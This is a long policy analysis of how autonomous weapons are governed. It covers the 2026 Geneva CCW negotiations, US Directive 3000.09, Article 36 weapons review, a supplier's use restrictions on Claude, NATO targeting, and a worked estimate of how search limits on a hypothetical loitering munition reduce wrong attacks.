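The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". "Human" describes both nouns in the old wording but may describe only "judgement" in the new one. According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that the change could let a machine supply the control.

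Pakistan explained in 2025 why it wanted both judgement and control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. Without control, a commander could recognise that an attack has become unlawful but be unable to stop it.

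According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel welcomed the change and argued that the old phrase could easily be read as a demand for continuous human control over the system. People can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain said that controls exercised by humans were only one part of the controls that compliance might require, and that the critical thing was to keep human judgement in applying the law.

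Singapore objected to a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. It doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in the few seconds an air-defence weapon may have to respond to an incoming threat. This is a good argument about air defence, but it applies poorly to a munition that searches a valley for forty minutes, which leaves a person much more time to intervene.

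The ICRC accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They can do this partly by limiting where and when the weapon operates. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada set the condition that the text continue to have humans determine how much control is necessary.

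The new wording probably changes less for designers than the argument about it suggests. A timer or a boundary restrains the munition without anyone acting during the flight, and the December draft already accepted such devices. But the new wording gives less support than the old to people who say that an operator must be able to respond if, for example, a bus stops beside the target.

### Predicting and explaining what the weapon does

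By June 2026 the Chair's draft included a demand that had not been in the December list: states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of a weapon to an adequate degree. Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that the meaning of terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" was unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded the next day with definitions from AI and robotics, which Hankyoreh 21 reports:

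- Predictability means reliably anticipating the system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Traceability means recording and preserving its inputs, outputs and behaviour, so that people can reconstruct them later.
- Explainability means understanding those inputs, outputs and behaviour, and the system's performance, under foreseeable conditions.

Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches a result can better find and correct its biases.

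The Chair kept the paragraph in the 3 September draft and clarified what the terms required. Hankyoreh 21 found none of the terms in the adopted report, so the group must have removed them in the last day and a half.

The complaint about vagueness was not a strong reason to delete the paragraph, since definitions were available and delegates could have amended them. The deletion affects design because traceability, as the Nottingham representative defined it, would require the munition to record or transmit its sensor readings, its matches and the commands it received. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the munition misidentified a bus as a radar vehicle or the commander sent it to the wrong valley.

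The group also dropped a proposed ban on using a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already limited these weapons to lawful uses. Israel said that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Austria found the objections hard to understand because the ban had long been in the text and, in its view, fully reflected existing law.

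The American and Israeli reasons are hard to reconcile. The United States argued that the ban merely repeated existing law, in which case deleting it would change nothing, but Israel objected that existing law does not contain it. The ICRC agreed with Austria on the substance, having said in August that the ban was essential because the ban gave practical form to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

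### What and whom the weapon may attack

Under the December draft, states would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets this term as objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. The Chair's July draft no longer contained the restriction, and the ICRC failed to have it restored.

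The ICRC's reason was that other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, can lose their military status before the weapon strikes. The hypothetical munition would satisfy the dropped restriction because it targets only air-defence vehicles. Without the restriction, the list does not specifically prohibit a designer from giving the same munition a target profile that matches a bus, although the general rules on distinction still apply.

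The list also lacks a ban on weapons that target people. The December draft prohibited attacks on civilians, as the law already does, but not target profiles that represent soldiers. The ICRC proposed to ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It was also concerned about uses outside war. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor that reacts to a human shape cannot easily apply that test. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons. The concern about combat depends partly on how well sensors can recognise surrender, but the concerns about policing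 and about armed groups and criminals would remain even if sensors improved greatly.

### Which parts of a network count as the weapon

All of these measures apply to a "system", so designers need to know what belongs to it. The adopted definition, in paragraph 25, covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

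Earlier drafts referred to an "integrated combination", wording from November 2024 quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Article 36 (2025) warned that "integrated" could imply a single physical unit, although an army might spread one weapon's functions across several units. Later versions required "functional" integration, so a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

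The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the final wording is looser, because components can "operate together" when circumstances connect them, even if no engineer deliberately integrated them. Suppose a ground radar detects a vehicle, a drone films it, software on a server compares the footage with a target profile, and a distant launcher fires. The next day, a different drone and launcher may do the same. The combination of components that makes up the autonomous weapon has changed, and nobody could have fully specified it in advance.

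The word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could include a radar that has never contributed to an autonomous attack but is able to. States might then have to put the radar through a weapons review, although it is not a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it. The Chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms that delegations interpreted in different ways.

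On the evening of 4 September, the Chair recorded that only a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or primary function. A gun built to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to meet the definition if it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft on its own.

The Chair also explained that people planning or carrying out an attack have determined a "specific group of targets" if they have picked out a particular formation. If they have specified only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system remains within the definition. The definition therefore covers the loitering munition, since its commander has chosen only a category and a place. It may not cover missiles that divide a chosen column of tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew a similar distinction.

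But no weapon identifies targets entirely by itself. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the target profile and decide how close a match must be before launch. It recommends asking which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. For a network, engineers could at least use the answers to decide where to place a limit or an abort command, even if lawyers still disagreed about whether the radar was part of the weapon.

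### The Review Conference of November 2026

The list then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the list did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text. JURIST reported that by the middle of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

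The conference gave the GGE a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland and Belgium were the main advocates of a binding protocol, which they wanted states to negotiate within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Panama had said in September that without human control it would be hard to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime.

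The United States preferred voluntary norms, in keeping with its view that technology would soon overtake any fixed standard. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. An earlier Russian working paper had also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Turkey had taken a similar position, telling the GGE that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

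The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants binding rules that go beyond existing law, including the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a prohibition on anti-personnel systems. The Swiss president of the conference, Ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the mandate as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented anything stronger.

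The same rule will apply in 2028, so the governments that refused a treaty mandate will be able to refuse the treaty itself. In the meantime, no new CCW rule requires a manufacturer to fit the munition with a timer or a commander to limit its search to one valley. Any such requirement has to come from existing law or from a state's own directives and weapons reviews.

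## Military directives and legal review

The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since November 2012, eighteen months before CCW states first met to discuss them. Directive 3000.09 sets duties for the people who design, buy, test and use such weapons for the US military, and it applies from the proposal stage. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. It mainly turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow.

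### What the directive asks of designers

The directive's central rule, kept from 2012, is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgement. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. Horowitz had the job of updating the directive in 2022, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, annotated the updated version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz and Scharre had argued in 2015 that an informed decision to use a weapon can be enough, so it is unsurprising that the directive takes a similar line.

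The American directive requires the operator's interface to show which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself. The interface must also report the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. For the hypothetical loitering munition, this could mean a screen showing the search area, the time left and the state of the radio link, plus a log of sensor matches for later review. The Geneva group deleted its demands for traceability and explainability in September 2026, so the directive is stricter than the international text on this point.

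Testing must also give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The munition therefore needs a reliable clock, a way to find its position when an enemy jams satellite navigation, and a rule for what to do at the edge of the valley or after forty minutes. It must also be able to end the engagement by itself when jamming cuts it off from the operator.

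The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander who intends a ten-hour search of a whole province could satisfy the rule with a munition that reliably stops after ten hours.

Before a weapon enters service, its developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, checking that both meet their specification and that the specification suits the real task. The weapon must then undergo realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. For the munition, testers would want to include decoys, jamming and civilian trucks that resemble air-defence vehicles. They must also look for unexpected emergent behaviour and test later software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no number and does not require the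 lowest possible risk.

### Approval before development and before fielding

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

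| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes the necessary capabilities | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the intended limits, stop or ask | No separate check, though the general testing rule still applies |
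| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risks to them | No separate check |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Realistic test plans exist | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
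| Training and interface | No separate check | Operators have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The earlier approval probably influences design more, because adding a second radio or a better position sensor to a finished munition is expensive. A weapon labeled a prototype still needs the later approval before any operational use, since the directive counts such use as fielding.

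There is little public evidence about how well the directive works. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. Officials may have held reviews in secret, the exemptions may cover nearly everything the military wanted, or developers may have avoided weapons that would need approval. Each explanation implies something different about the directive's effect, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

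### The exemptions and the waiver

Mines fall outside the directive altogether. Four kinds of weapon fall within it but do not need the senior approvals:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment. The Phalanx gun would normally qualify.
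- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships and fire only at equipment.
- Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jamming it.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the hardest to apply. Like the Geneva definition, the directive distinguishes between a chosen formation and a category of target, so a munition needs approval if its crew sends it to find any air-defence vehicle in a valley. But suppose a drone has just filmed three such vehicles beside a bridge, and the crew launches the munition so that its sensor is likely to have nothing else in view when it switches on. The directive treats this use as semi-autonomous, even though the munition might be physically identical.

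The exemption thus depends on intended use, whereas the definition adopted in Geneva depends on capability. Officials must document that a weapon qualifies, both before development and before fielding, and commanders may not use it outside the exemption without approval. This restriction is only procedural, but designers could reinforce it by requiring the crew to enter the positions of particular vehicles and by leaving out the wide-area search mode.

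In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklists, but the general duties to design for human judgement, test the weapon and review its legality still apply because they appear elsewhere in the directive. However, the waiver removes the check by officials outside the programme, who might have noticed if its staff had neglected those duties.

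### Whether the 2023 text still stands

No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is probably still in force, but its future is much less certain.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy requiring every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the strategy "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The strategy probably did not do so formally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the directive was still in force. The same article says, more cautiously, that the January strategy implied a reassessment of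 earlier restraints.

According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That deadline passed in early September. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

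Some analysts wanted a revision for other reasons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomed putting the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, but argued that a revision would matter only if it updated the definition of an autonomous weapon. People still apply that definition to a single drone or munition, while armed forces increasingly fight with software that connects many of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also preferred an update over a complete rewrite.

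The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the new body would be the military's twelfth combatant command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the 2023 directive, its commander would be responsible for keeping each weapon within the uses officials had approved.

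Hegseth also issued guidance in November to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would already be exempt from the senior review because they are supervised defences that fire only at equipment.

Some members of Congress want to extend the directive's controls or write them into law. NOTUS reported in June that a defence bill would require human judgement without explaining what that would involve. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing. A House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers were concerned about software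 that generates target lists, which can shape an attack long before anyone launches a weapon.

### British and Australian policy

Britain addresses autonomous weapons through its policy on AI. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could provide this by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits on its operation in advance. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, followed in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons, and puts five principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and project teams to assess ethical risks.

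The American Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, while the British JSP 936 covers AI. A munition that recognises radar signals by fixed rules, without machine learning, is an autonomous weapon under the directive but may fall outside JSP 936. JSP 936 can, however, apply to the kind of planning software that the House committee wants to add to the directive.

Australian units have less guidance. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offered draft procedures for units because the army had not yet released any through its formal doctrine process. The article also found three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners and others. Coalition partners that shared the loitering munition might therefore need to agree on one set of launch rules. Otherwise, each could apply a different standard to the same weapon.

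### Weapons review under Article 36

A government can rewrite its own directives, but most states also have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, and a state that buys a finished weapon must also review it.

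Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. With a rifle, the last answer depends mostly on accuracy, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. With a loitering munition, it also depends on how well the software distinguishes air-defence vehicles from similar civilian trucks, so lawyers need the engineers' test results. They may conclude that the munition is lawful in unpopulated areas but not in a town. That conclusion should become a condition in the operating manual or, better, a limit in the software.

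More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but researchers have generally found only about twenty or fewer with a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without announcing it, since the protocol does not require states to publish their findings or describe their methods. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any acquisition or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

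Modifications are a particular problem for software that learns from data. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's recognition software to detect a new kind of missile carrier. Training adjusts many of the numerical values that determine the software's output, so it can unintentionally change how the software responds to other objects. The munition might recognise the new carrier but also mistake a fire engine for one. Tests of the earlier version cannot rule this out.

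Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures are large enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Someone has to judge whether each change is large enough, and a dozen updates could each seem minor but together produce a very different weapon. Reviewers would therefore do better to compare each update with the version they approved than with the previous version.

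The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI weapon on new data, but a military that updates its software every week cannot hold a full legal review every week. Lawyers and engineers would have to agree beforehand which changes need a new review and which need only pass automated tests. The Geneva list no longer includes further review after significant modifications. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a November report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems.

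### What manufacturers have to do

Horan and colleagues' main finding is that the GGE's text places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities, partly because the talks are between states and concern what states must do. A government can impose the measures on a company through its laws or contracts, which is how Directive 3000.09 affects manufacturers. A company must fit a disarming timer to a munition if the army's specification requires one, but if a foreign customer does not ask for a timer, the GGE's text does not directly require the company to include one, although export rules might.

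Horan and colleagues recommend stronger technical standards and a structured way for industry and independent experts to inform future rules. Standards would be particularly useful for features such as boundaries and abort commands, because a company could build these features into every version and buyers could compare products.

Manufacturers also have broader responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* (Baydas, 2025) applies to the sector. But the principles are not a treaty, and they contain no specific guidance on designing autonomous weapons.

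### Restrictions set by AI suppliers

A supplier can also prohibit certain uses of its product. Anthropic, an American AI company, did this with its language model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the defence department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not regard these limits as a security risk before its dispute with Anthropic. It awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while the limits were in place.

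That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

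Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the department had enough evidence to fear that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

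On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it.

Opponents of supplier restrictions argue that an army cannot base its plans on software whose maker might object to a lawful mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that a critical supplier may keep control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable when a supplier can interfere during an operation, but it applies less well to Anthropic's terms, because the company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the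 department used Claude.

For the same reason, the terms gave people little control over any weapon. Anthropic could have tried to train Claude to refuse such tasks, which would be harder to ignore than a contract. But military customers fear unexpected refusals, and the department could still turn to a more permissive supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

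The dispute produced information that a weapons review should use. Anthropic said it based its limits on knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Reviewers of a weapon that relied on such a model would want that knowledge whether or not the contract permitted the use. This knowledge is more important under the "any lawful use" policy, which leaves restrictions to the law and the department's own directives.

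### Can rules that a government can rewrite provide control?

A government can change the directives that restrain it. In the United States, one official can waive the senior review, and a president can order a rewrite in 90 days. Human Rights Watch called even the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the risks. A treaty would be much harder to abandon, but even if the Geneva talks produce one, governments will have to ratify it and change their procurement rules. The directive has already applied to American programmes for fourteen years. If staff follow it, a munition that needs approval cannot enter formal development without a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

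The directive is therefore the better instrument for influencing weapons that engineers are designing now, but it does little to guarantee how later ones will be designed. Some of its effects would last even if the directive were rewritten. A munition built with a mechanical disarming timer keeps it unless someone pays to remove it, although the next model might not have one. Software limits are less durable because an update can delete them.

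Even without a treaty, legislation could make the rules harder to loosen. The 2023 directive takes many of its AI requirements from the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy, which the department can revise separately. U.S. Senate bill S. 4697 defines those principles as the ones in effect on 1 January 2025, so later revisions would not change the bill's definition. Writing "human judgment" into law would achieve less if the department could still decide how much is appropriate. The proposed duty to report incidents and testing may be more useful, since it would give Congress some evidence of whether the directive's checks work.

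## Control through mission planning

A weapons review may approve a munition for unpopulated areas, but someone still has to decide whether a particular valley is unpopulated on a given morning. Armed forces make such decisions during mission planning. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that people exercise control throughout this planning, and that those who debate only the weapon overlook most of that control. Ekelhof drew on NATO doctrine and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders.

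### Control without a decisive trigger pull

On the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to strike a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point, recommended weapons and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot typically does not see the compound and does no legal analysis during the flight.

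By the time this pilot attacks, intelligence staff have studied the compound, lawyers have checked it and a commander has approved the attack. The pilot's role in the cockpit, taken alone, is uncomfortably close to that of an operator who presses "fire" whenever prompted. Ekelhof calls the whole process distributed control, because many people make the critical decisions at different times, with no single moment of ultimate decision. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) places these decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Umbrello later adopted this operational view in work on design.

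Ekelhof thinks that discussions of meaningful human control usually focus too narrowly on the operator and the weapon. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff disagrees and holds that the concept already covered the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that people create to uphold control. If Roff is right, Ekelhof has described a way to achieve meaningful human control rather than an alternative to it.

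### What people decide in each phase

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, begins the targeting process by setting the goals of a campaign and approving broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then runs a cycle of six phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. The last column shows how they apply to the invented loitering munition.

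| Phase | What people decide | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and guidance | What the force should achieve, and within which limits | The commander wants to weaken air defences before an air raid |
| 2. Target development | Which targets serve those goals, and whether attacking them is lawful | Staff approve air-defence vehicles as a category |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon suits the target, and what civilian harm to expect | Staff compare the munition with a guided bomb or with jamming |
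| 4. Decision and assignment | Which unit attacks, with what and under which restrictions | The commander assigns a unit and restricts it to one valley |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | When and how to attack, and whether to go ahead | The unit checks new reconnaissance, sets the forty minutes and launches |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked and was lawful | Staff find out what the munition hit |

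The second phase takes up much of the time and staff. Analysts first study how an enemy system works as a whole, since a target may matter mostly for its links to other targets. Other staff then check that the intelligence is still correct and that an attack would fit the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement. Finally, working groups and a board review the targets, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a large fire and ruin the plant beyond repair, so planners need someone who knows refineries to avoid this.

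Such analysis can take months, and preparing targets in a country that NATO is not in conflict with is politically awkward. Ekelhof warns that forces could therefore run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a war starting, and begin only reacting to events. They would then be most tempted to use a munition that finds its own targets, when they have done the least planning for its use.

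The process does not describe every use of force. Ekelhof leaves out self-defence systems such as the Phalanx gun, because there is no time for an elaborate targeting cycle when a missile is seconds away.

### What is left after launch

Execution has its own steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The munition carries out the first five by itself. If it has a working link, people can still watch it and abort the attack. Otherwise they can only assess the result and decide whether to launch another.

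Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, calls the moment after which nobody can influence the violent effects the "point of no return". For a sniper, it is the trigger pull. For a cruise missile that a crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform sent to find and attack tanks on its own, it is the platform's launch, even though it may not fire until much later. An abort link moves a munition's point of no return later, but jamming the link can move it back to launch.

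According to Roorda, whoever lets the process pass this point must be convinced that the effects will be lawful. This requires knowing the present situation, how the weapon will behave, what may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. A commander who is not convinced should postpone the attack, plan further or cancel it. Roorda adds that the law requires the effects to be lawful but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A crude weapon can therefore be lawful in the right place, while a very sophisticated one may need tighter restrictions because its commander finds it harder to predict.

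This is a good answer to people who think a machine must be able to apply the laws of war before anyone may use it. But it does not make the munition equivalent to the F-16, because NATO planners had examined the compound itself, whereas the munition's planners have examined only a category of vehicle. Roorda explains that when a unit comes across a member of an approved category, NATO's process requires it to collect more data and obtain approval before attacking. In the munition, a match with the target profile replaces that step. Amoroso and Tamburrini objected to placing control in mission planning because of this gap. When control is distributed, a pilot need not decide everything, but someone must have decided on the specific object the weapon hits, or on a place and time in which every likely match is a lawful target.

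### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, explains how a commander might get such a place and time. According to the report, users must have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the specific environment, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. Three kinds of control serve these aims, and the table applies them to the munition.

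| | Engineers, during design | Commander and staff, before launch | Operators and troops, during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon's parameters of use | Write a narrow target profile; provide settings for area and time; add a fail-safe | Set the valley, the forty minutes and any no-strike areas | Change or end the search, if the link allows |
| Environment | Usually nothing | Choose an empty valley; warn civilians; close the road | Keep watching the valley; keep the road closed |
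| Human-machine interaction | Build the link, the display and the abort command | Train the crew; decide who watches and when they must step in | Watch, veto or abort |

Experts at the project's workshop in June 2019 disagreed about why these controls are necessary. Some thought better technology would gradually reduce the need for them, while others thought the law limits autonomy however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, which makes the scheme useful for planners. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* similarly treats knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings as the basis for choosing a weapon and restricting where people use it.

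When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. A weapon that attacks incoming missiles may act too fast for people to supervise it closely, so its users need stricter limits on its targets and surroundings. Air-defence crews use radar and radio to tell civilian aircraft and ships to keep away while a system is active. Armies tried the same approach on land with fences and warning signs around minefields. Boulanin and colleagues judge that those measures failed to protect civilians, and states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A barrier works only while somebody maintains it, so closing a road for forty minutes is a much more credible safeguard than fencing a field for ten years.

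Commanders also need to plan how many people will supervise the weapons. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer overall. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and ten would need twenty-one. A commander with three people could supervise only one munition to that standard, even if the screens could display all ten.

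Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is spread over many people, but they argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, which allow users to make judgements about a specific attack. Good design and a careful campaign plan would not excuse a commander who launched the munition without checking the valley.

### How limits reduce exposure

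A simple calculation shows how much the limits on a search matter. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the valley is not empty after all, and contains civilian vehicles that look somewhat like air-defence vehicles to the munition's sensor. Then:

expected wrong attacks = look-alike vehicles per square kilometre × area searched × chance of misidentifying each one

With 2 look-alikes per square kilometre and a 0.5% chance of misidentifying each one, a search of 30 square kilometres covers 60 look-alikes and gives 0.3 expected wrong attacks. A search of 5 square kilometres covers 10 look-alikes and gives 0.05, or an average of one wrong attack in every twenty missions.

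This assumes that the traffic doesn't move. If another look-alike drives into the smaller area every two minutes, a forty-minute search covers 20 more vehicles and a ten-minute search only 5 more.

| Search | Look-alikes covered | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km², no traffic | 60 | 0.3 |
| 5 km², no traffic | 10 | 0.05 |
| 5 km², forty minutes of traffic | 30 | 0.15 |
| 5 km², ten minutes of traffic | 15 | 0.075 |

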